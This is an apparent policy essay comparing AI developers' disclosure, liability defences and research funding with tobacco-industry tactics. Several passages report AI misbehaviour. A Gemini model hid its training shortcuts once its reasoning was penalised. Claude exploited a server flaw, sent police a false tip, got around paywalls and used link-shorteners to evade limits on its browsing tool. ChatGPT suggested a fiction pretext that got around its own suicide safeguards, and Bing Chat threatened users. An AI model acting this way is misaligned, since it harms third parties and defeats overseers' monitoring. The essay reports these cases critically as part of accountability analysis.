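A developer also has to publish its model card on time. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a key safety report, apparently breaking promises to the US government and at international summits. In May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) still classed the model as a preview and put off the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available. But the public was already using the model, and calling it a preview did not change its risks.

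Google disclosed far more two generations later. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on outside testing, loss of control, and "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". This may be partly because a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety report when they release a new model of the most capable kind, so such reports are no longer entirely voluntary.

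*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's training mistakes in more detail than the law required. Models of this type write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether the model is cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised this written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google could have published only the 61 percent fall, which would have looked like progress. Instead, it used the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

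### Incidents on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described cases in which Claude had affected real people and companies, rather than the invented ones a model usually deals with in tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts the cases into four kinds: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

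Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one of the forms to the police. Its job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

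Anthropic informed the Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

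If Anthropic found the tip only in early October, that delay reflects poor monitoring rather than concealment. But if it found the tip in the summer, it kept a police force uninformed for weeks. Anthropic published its account two days after notifying the police, so it may have waited to tell them until the report was nearly ready.

Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as "minimal". It named none of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police department identified itself as the force that received the tip. In a statement that appears in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department put more weight on the "real victims, grieving families and investigators" involved in unsolved cases. Both descriptions are fair, since the tip wasted almost no police time,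 but only because the spam filter caught it.

Still, outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this. Anthropic had earlier reported more serious incidents, in which models attacked real systems during security tests. It traced them to a setup error that connected the models to the open internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. To find such cases, it searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that wanted deniability would not have run that search. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in all its internal tests after the October findings. OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September.

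### Energy, water and jobs

Companies are more inclined to play down energy and water use, mainly by reporting it per query. In June 2025 Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, but he did not explain how he got the figures. That August Google published a paper that explained its method and estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water. The research group Epoch AI had independently estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query, so the companies are probably reporting electricity use per query honestly.

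These per-prompt figures are also not very informative. A figure for the median text prompt excludes the heaviest uses, such as generating video or running an agent for hours, and Google left out the energy it takes to train a model. Shaolei Ren, who studies the water use of computing at the University of California, Riverside, objected that Google had counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water used to generate their electricity. Neither company published enough about the number and type of its prompts for anyone to calculate a total. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, and expected this to more than double by 2030.

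Local water use can be even harder to find out. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, officials went to court to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city dropped the case in 2022, and the records showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The dispute began before ChatGPT was released, but data centres for AI raise the same question about disclosure in many more places.

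Some developers have predicted worse job losses than researchers have found so far. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. In independent research that year, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole. These studies could not refute Amodei's forecast, because it was about the future, but he was not playing down the harm. The public still cannot see which customers cut staff after buying AI. Employers know this better than AI developers do, and they have their own reasons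 to keep quiet or to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### Which harms come out early

Developers have generally been quickest to disclose how their models behave in tests, often on the day of release. They also warned of human extinction early, before anyone could have sued over it. They took longer to disclose incidents that affected outsiders, nearly three months in the case of the police tip. OpenAI published its estimates of how many users were in distress almost three years after it launched ChatGPT, and two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. If Florida is right that internal safety warnings exist, they will probably come out only if a court or a subpoena requires it.

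The lawsuit may have prompted the estimates, but OpenAI had already studied the subject. In March 2025 it published research with the MIT Media Lab that included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. By contrast, Meta had stopped Project Mercury and had not published the pilot's results.

Legal risk would explain this order fairly well, since an admission about a suicidal user may become evidence in a bereaved family's lawsuit, while a bad test result has no victim. A more innocent explanation is that a company can schedule a test before release, but harm to users builds up slowly and is hard to tell apart from troubles they already had. Both explanations probably apply, and the incidents on real websites suggest that slow detection accounts for at least some of the delay.

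### Choosing the tests and the wording

Critics can reply that voluntary disclosure is itself selective, since the company decides what to test, when to publish and how to describe the result. OpenAI's distress figures partly support this. OpenAI defined a good reply and chose the difficult conversations. It brought in outside clinicians to rate the replies, but they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even an honest score depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic likewise decided for itself that the effects of Claude's actions were minimal, and withheld details that others would need to check this.

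Unlike the tobacco companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published findings that embarrass them, including some that outsiders were unlikely to discover. At least for the harms they have chosen to study, they have more control over how much emphasis a problem gets than over whether the public hears of it. For other harms, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has never measured the harm or has measured it and kept the results private.

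One sign of a company's good faith is that it keeps publishing the same measurement after the results get worse. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first ones, because its definitions and tools would change. This warning is reasonable in a new field, but unless OpenAI also runs the old test on each new model, outsiders will not know whether a better score reflects a safer chatbot or a different definition.

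## Placing responsibility for safety on the user

A company can admit that its product sometimes causes harm and still blame the person who used it. The company attributes the harm to the user's choice or misuse, provides warnings and optional controls, and points to them when someone sues. This argument works best when the danger is already public, so even AI developers that publish their models' failures can use it.

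### Smokers who knew the risk

For about forty years after smokers began suing in 1954, American cigarette makers paid them no damages. One reason was that juries could blame the smoker. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knowingly accepts a danger may lose the right to compensation. Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame between the two sides, and the plaintiff's share of it reduces the award.

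Rose Cipollone, who had started smoking at 16, died of lung cancer in 1984. Four years later, a New Jersey jury found that the cigarette maker Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, when federal law began to require a warning on every pack. But the jury put 80 percent of the blame on Cipollone, so under state law her family got nothing for the missing warning. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises it made in its advertising, but an appeal court overturned the award. For the years after 1966, cigarette companies could point to the warning label as a defense.

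The defence also worked abroad. In 2014 South Korea's Supreme Court found no defect in the warnings on cigarettes, because newspapers had reported the dangers for decades and smokers widely recognised them. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a commentary on the ruling, replies that long-term smokers often start as children, who may not fully understand the danger, and that addiction then limits their freedom to stop.

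Outside court, the same idea served as an argument against regulation. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* quotes Terry Sanford, a governor of North Carolina, who called smokers "consumers by their own free choice". *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* reports that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco were still stressing consumer choice between 2011 and 2021, and argues that this covertly blames smokers who fail to choose the companies' newer products. Yet according to *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, about 90 percent of smokers in the US, Canada, Australia and the UK want to quit and regret having started.

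Smokers disagree about who is to blame. In the focus groups described in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, one man said he couldn't blame the tobacco companies because he had "the ultimate choice". Another told a woman who took full responsibility that she had never had the chance to choose responsibly, because she "didn't know" what she was smoking.

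The defence weakened when the plaintiff was not a smoker or when the claim was fraud. From 1994 the states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, and the companies could not argue that these plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a smoker's share of the blame does not reduce compensation if the jury finds that the company intentionally did wrong. The ruling seems right, since a company that misled its customers about a danger should not be able to blame them for accepting it.

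### Terms, disclaimers and lessons

AI developers place responsibility on users first through their terms of use. OpenAI's terms forbid several harmful uses, tell users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth, and limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. Such terms have a legitimate purpose, because they let a developer close a fraudster's account, but they are less dependable in court. The law professor Eric Goldman told KQED, for a story about a lawsuit against the AI developer xAI, that courts are "inconsistent" about whether terms bind users, and that this often depends on how the interface presents them. In California, minors can also cancel most contracts they enter.

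Disclaimers about errors have already helped OpenAI in court. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who got this answer had seen warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and soon established that the story was false. A disclaimer is a fair defence when the user can check the output and has reason to. It does much less for someone who is losing touch with reality, because it relies on the judgement that the illness impairs.

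AI literacy programmes teach people to use AI products carefully. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million for a training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers. The academy aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. Teachers need this training whoever pays for it, but it may also bring the companies customers and encourage the view that harm comes from careless use.

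The poor record of the tobacco industry's youth programmes is a reason to test whether AI literacy programmes work. Philip Morris ran advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking. In 2006, researchers found that older teenagers who had been more exposed to these advertisements thought smoking was less harmful and were more likely to intend to smoke. This was a correlation, and AI literacy programmes may work better, but a company's sponsorship of safety education is not evidence that the education makes anyone safer.

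### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam killed himself. They brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT became Adam's "confidant and therapist". They also allege that OpenAI had technology to identify and stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

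OpenAI answered in November. In a passage that Futurism quotes, its lawyers wrote that if anything could be called a cause of the death, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* lists the rules he apparently broke, which require users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safeguards.

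The company also made arguments that do not depend on its terms. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). According to TechSpot, he had also told the chatbot that he had raised his dose of a medication that made him suicidal. OpenAI said the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the court needed "the full picture", PC Gamer reported. It filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot judge which side quoted them more fairly.

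The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Adam's parents say he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. They say ChatGPT itself suggested one of these reasons when it told him it could discuss suicide for fiction. They also say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened.

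OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier illness is serious, because the family has to show that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Its argument from the terms is much weaker. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, although foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. A company that forbids people to use its chatbot for suicide has plainly foreseen that some will try. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT offered help, but also that it repeatedly detected the danger and kept talking. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That is a fault in the product, not the user, although the statement does not prove that the company knew of it while Adam was alive.

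Blaming the user also opens the user's life to investigation in a lawsuit. Futurism reports that OpenAI's lawyers pressed the family for a list of people who attended Adam's funeral, and for eulogies, photographs and videos from the service. Some of this material may be relevant to the cause of death, but such demands could discourage other families from suing.

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), a judge combined the Raine case with 11 others for joint handling and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it, presumably because they had sued first and expected delay. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raine case does not appear to have reached trial.

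A central question in all of these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would remove the strict liability claims and require families to prove that the company was careless. In a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. That ruling does not bind the California court, and Character.AI has since settled.

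### Optional controls and defaults

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent. A *Washington Post* columnist who tested the controls bypassed them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account.

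The best figures on how many families use such tools come from social media, and they are very low. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to the *Washington Post*, and only a single-digit percentage of those teenagers' parents had changed any settings. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the Senate that about 200,000 parents used its supervision tool, while Snapchat had some 20 million teenage users in the United States, or roughly one parent for every hundred teenagers. Use may have grown since, and parents might take more interest in a chatbot. But a company that offered only these tools would leave most of its young users unprotected.

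Low use of parental controls does not mean that parents are negligent, because a control is useful only to a parent who suspects a danger, and the danger from chatbots is much less familiar than the danger from cigarettes was by the 1980s. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias killed himself in April 2026, has joined the suits against OpenAI. He told reporters that the family had believed Mathias was "totally safe" with ChatGPT, and that his son would not have touched it had he known of a risk. A company facing such a parent can hardly claim, as the tobacco industry did, that everyone knew.

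Defaults reach far more people. In 2024 Instagram began placing teenagers in restricted accounts automatically, and Meta reported the next year that 97 percent of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Teenagers that age needed a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure is weak evidence of what they wanted, but it does show how much the default setting matters. The states that settled with Meta applied the same principle by requiring time limits that only a parent can lift.

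Default protections can still fail. In 2025 the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged 30 ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. Defaults also have drawbacks for users. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages and restricting accounts that probably belong to minors, without waiting for a parent to act. This inevitably restricts some adults by mistake. According to TechSpot, the company also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. Depending on how ChatGPT refuses, that rule could turn away a teenager who has told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts.

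### Where the defence holds

The best argument for placing some responsibility on users is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A drill maker can list most of the ways its product might injure someone, but a chatbot maker cannot, because the same software writes poems, contracts and computer code. Blocking everything that could conceivably contribute to harm would make the product useless to the great majority of users, who mean no harm.

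Courts already hold some users responsible. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and nobody seriously argued that OpenAI should pay. Businesses that deploy a chatbot have duties too. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him. The tribunal was right to reject the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, because Air Canada knew its fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them.

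OpenAI also has a better case when a user conceals a plan to hurt others. It is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The strength of this defence depends on what the gunman told ChatGPT. If he asked only ordinary questions about firearms and the campus, few people would have recognised a threat, but if he described his intentions, OpenAI would be much closer to its position in the Raine case.

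The defence fails when the developer can foresee the misuse, detect it as it happens, and reasonably prevent it. Courts are moving towards such questions, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), and the choices they examine include warnings, defaults, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. Developers also can't rely on terms of use against a victim who never accepted them. One of the suits joined with the Raines' comes from the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions.

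Any defendant may argue in court that a user was at fault, and doing so is not in itself deceptive. It starts to resemble the tobacco industry's conduct if the company had previously told the same users that they were safe. The states suing OpenAI make roughly this accusation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states count the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of a false appearance of safety. OpenAI can reply that its terms always required a parent's consent for anyone under 18. But a parent who saw the rating in an app store had little reason to expect that OpenAI would later cite a 16-year-old's age in its defence.

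## Funding and selecting research

The studies researchers have published partly determine what a company could have foreseen and what its users could have known. A company can influence that record by choosing which studies to fund, release, and show to people who have no time to read the others. It can make the same choices when it submits evidence to regulators or funds a think tank.

### How true results can mislead

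Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of this tactic based on the tobacco industry's research committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising research that suited the industry. They wanted to know whether such selective promotion could mislead people even if every study was sound and every reader considered all the evidence they received.

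In the model, scientists compare two options, such as an old and a new medical treatment. They all know that the old one works half the time. The new one works either slightly more or slightly less often, say 55 or 45 percent of the time, and is in fact better, but the scientists don't know that. Each starts with a random level of confidence that the new treatment is better. Those who think it probably is test it a fixed number of times in each round and share the results with colleagues. Everyone who sees a result then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rounds continue until all the scientists are more than 99 percent sure that the new treatment is better, or until none of them is still testing it.

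Policymakers run no tests themselves. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by the same rule as the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results but passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly. In the tobacco case, the propagandist would succeed if policymakers still doubted that cigarettes were dangerous after scientists had accepted it.

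Chance alone produces plenty of misleading results for a propagandist to use. If a new treatment actually succeeds 55 percent of the time, a study of 10 trials has about a 26 percent chance of showing success in fewer than half of them. That chance falls to about 13 percent with 100 trials and below 0.1 percent with 1,000.

Suppose an observer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 55 or 45 percent, and the propagandist shows them five studies, each with 4 successes in 10. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 55 percent by 55/45, or 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. A study with 4 successes and 6 failures therefore multiplies the odds by (9/11)², or about 0.67, and five such studies multiply them by (9/11)¹⁰, or about 0.13. The observer started with odds of 1 to 1, so they now give the true rate, 55 percent, a probability of about 12 percent.

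All five studies are genuine, and 4 out of 10 is the mildest result that counts as unfavourable. But scientists would need to run about 19 studies on average to get five unfavourable ones, and someone who saw all 19 would typically end up about 98 percent sure of the truth.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the full model as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief in the truth after each round is B′ = Yₚ × Yₛ × B, where B is the belief before it. The scientists' factor, Yₛ, is always above 1, and the propagandist's, Yₚ, is always below 1. If their product is below 1, each round of research moves policymakers away from the truth even as the scientists approach it. In many of the simulations, the scientists agreed on the right answer while policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one. A long scientific debate can therefore help an industry even if the scientists eventually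 reach the right answer.

Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the true difference between the options was larger, and when each study was bigger. Adding scientists didn't necessarily help. If policymakers still heard from the same number, the extra research mainly gave the propagandist more flukes to pass on. A propagandist that ran its own studies did best by making them tiny. With 1,000 trials, it could run each as a separate study and publish only the 450 or so failures, making the treatment seem never to work. But passing on other people's flukes is cheaper and harder to discredit.

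The model shows that the tactic can work, but not that it explains the delay in regulating tobacco. Its policymakers are also rather gullible, because they treat the propagandist's studies as a fair sample. A more suspicious observer would ask how many studies had been done. A 55 percent success rate predicts five unfavourable results out of 19, whereas a 45 percent rate predicts nearly ten. But a company can keep the number of unpublished studies secret.

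A company can also fund scientists whose methods or subjects already suit it, which philosophers of science call industrial selection. Drug companies once supported researchers who tested heart drugs by measuring irregular heartbeats, and the drugs looked effective by that measure. Researchers later counted deaths and found that the drugs were killing patients. The tobacco industry likewise supported Wilhelm Hueper, who had convincingly shown that asbestos was linked to lung cancer. Cigarette makers could use his finding to draw attention away from smoking.

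### Six channels

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways technology companies can affect what scientists learn about their products. Companies can withhold internal research, publish selectively, design studies that are unlikely to find harm, fund selected academics, obstruct independent research, and give data only to chosen partners in collaborations that serve mainly to improve the company's image. Most of the paper's examples come from social media.

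The best-known AI example of burying research involves Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics. Gebru lost that job in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out anyway and became one of the most widely cited criticisms of the technology. At OpenAI, Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI, also had trouble over research he wanted to publish before he left in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Both complained in public, but outsiders rarely hear about studies that researchers drop without complaint.

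The evidence of biased design is mixed. In 2010 Facebook researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when looking for benefits to users' well-being. The experiment that paid people to leave Facebook before the 2020 election used a much stricter one, so an apparent 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump did not count as significant. Under the 2010 threshold, it would have counted as evidence that Facebook changed how people voted. But a study that tests many outcomes should use a stricter threshold, and outside academics helped run the 2020 experiment. The difference probably reflects better statistical practice more than an attempt to hide an effect.

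More troublingly, while academics in the same collaboration were studying how Facebook's feed affected users, Meta had 63 temporary measures in place against harmful content, which the published research did not disclose. The academics could analyse their data honestly and still describe a platform with less harmful content than people normally saw.

### Grants and dual posts

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made the best-known comparison between the technology and tobacco industries' funding of universities. They argued that tobacco money had four purposes: to make the companies look responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to steer scientists' choice of questions, and to find sympathetic academics. They then examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could trace, 52 percent had at some point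 received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had written about AI ethics, the share was 58 percent, or 97 percent (32 of 33) when past jobs and support during doctoral study were also included. The 97 percent figure counts a student internship the same as a major grant and leaves out 16 professors whose history was unclear. The Abdallas said that they could not prove any intent to influence academics, and that four elite universities might not be typical.

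Counting papers instead of careers gives a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent of the papers acknowledged funding from industry, while 51 percent acknowledged public or non-profit money. The industry share peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent by 2022. These are minimum figures, because they leave out unacknowledged funding and papers by companies' own staff. But industry-funded papers were three times as likely to be highly cited as those with public or non-profit funding, so the companies' influence is greater than their share of papers.

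Some academics also work for an AI developer while keeping their university posts. OpenAI has part-time "Economists in Residence" who are professors at Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School. It also takes on doctoral students as visiting researchers and supports 14 outside projects on AI and the economy. The projects could produce good research that would be impossible without the company's help. Supporting them also lets OpenAI choose which economists get that help, and this choice is enough for industrial selection to occur.

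OpenAI's economists published a fairly reassuring study in 2026. According to Morningstar, they estimated that 18 percent of American jobs are at "relatively higher risk" of being eliminated in the near term, and that even these are more likely to be reorganised or to expand. Readers cannot tell whether the team also ran analyses with less reassuring results. However, Anthropic's chief executive has predicted far worse job losses, so AI developers are not promoting one agreed message about jobs.

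Disclosing such ties would at least let readers take them into account. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a 2024 proposal on AI policy omitted the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Colleagues in the field would have known about most of these jobs, but a legislator might not have.

### Data, computing power and outside access

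Money may matter less than control of the data and computing power that researchers need. Scientists could study smokers without Philip Morris's permission, but only OpenAI has the full record of what people type into ChatGPT. Large companies also own much of the computing power used in AI research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on expert interviews, reports that industry often lacks formal ethics review for research on people, but describes industry's usage data and skilled researchers as extremely valuable.

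Social media companies have shown how quickly researchers can lose access to company data. For much of the 2010s, most of these companies let researchers collect data through official software connections, but they cut this back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, partly to protect privacy. X later told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow what spread on its platforms. Academics in an earlier Meta data-sharing programme waited almost two years for the data, then published several papers before discovering that many users were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the academics had no independent way to check what Meta gave them.

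Even a generous offer of data can exclude the most important question. In a current project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation, Meta is giving four research teams data on teenage users. The teams are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, so they cannot test Meta's internal finding that teenagers with body image problems saw more than three times as much content related to eating disorders as other teenagers did.

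AI developers let outsiders test their models, usually under tight limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that testers can often only send a model questions and read its answers, without examining its internal workings. The research organisation Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Developers have good reason to be careful about deeper access, which could help someone steal a model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. But security is a poor reason for the short deadlines, because another week of the same access would reveal few extra secrets. It would mainly take up staff time and delay the launch.

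The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share data with researchers, and the European Commission can fine those that break its rules. The Commission fined X €120 million over transparency, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government is joining the effort to overturn the fine. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The next month the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). This could give researchers their first legal claim to some of OpenAI's usage data, although it isn't yet clear how much of an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT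 counts as search.

### Does the money change the findings?

In medicine, studies funded by drug and device makers report better results for the sponsor's product than other studies do, and scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Researchers found both patterns by comparing funded and independent studies of the same question. No one appears to have made a similar comparison for AI research yet.

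The closest evidence concerns which topics researchers choose. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent ties between the authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found ties for 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent disclosed any. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to blame users. However, the share of papers with ties was about average in research on mental health, where Meta has most to lose.

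The analysis cannot show whether companies changed scientists' interests or simply supported people whose interests already suited them. It also did not compare findings within a topic. Two of its four authors disclosed that their research centre has accepted money and computing credits from Microsoft, yet they wrote a severe criticism of the industry. Such ties justify checking a study more carefully, but not assuming that it is wrong.

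*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers dealt with high-risk areas of real use, such as persuasion, medical advice or misinformation. Company interests alone therefore cannot explain the neglect, unless academics avoid these subjects because companies hold the data.

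Company research has also produced results that damage the companies. OpenAI worked on the trial in which heavier users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier. Google disclosed a training mistake in its account of developing Gemini 4 Argon, after which a model more often didn't mention its shortcuts. Anthropic has documented criminals using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, and political operators using it to run networks of fake accounts. But Strauss and colleagues point out that companies' disclosures concentrate on malicious users and contain much less about harm from ordinary commercial use. A company can publish a report about criminals more easily because it can present itself as having caught them.

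Medicine has a partial remedy in public registers, where researchers record a trial before they run it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest something similar for technology companies, which would have to disclose at least which experiments they had run, if not the results. With a register, the observer in the worked example would have known that there had been 19 studies, not five. A register would be harder to enforce at a company that already holds the data, because its staff could check the results before deciding whether to register the study.

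## Calls for more evidence and the delay of binding rules

A government can force companies to register their experiments only by passing a law, and people often object that nobody has yet shown enough harm to justify such laws. Cigarette makers relied on this objection for decades. In AI policy, investors with money at stake raise it, but so do elected officials, and so do academics who want AI regulated.

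### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof can be self-defeating. AI developers hold much of the evidence about what their products do and have little reason to publish findings that hurt them. If lawmakers wait for proof of harm before requiring disclosure, they may never get that proof.

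One of their examples is Bing Chat, which Microsoft announced in February 2023. The chatbot sometimes turned hostile and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from them.

Evidence can also be missing when nobody is hiding it. Laboratory tests are poor at predicting how a model will affect a whole society, and rare disasters produce no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Researchers may also not be looking very hard. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), a popular version of the same argument, cites a review of 100 prominent AI papers that found only 2 percent mentioned any negative potential of the technology.

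Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label. They list 15 process goals, and judged in February 2025 that the European Union fully met nine of them and the United States one.

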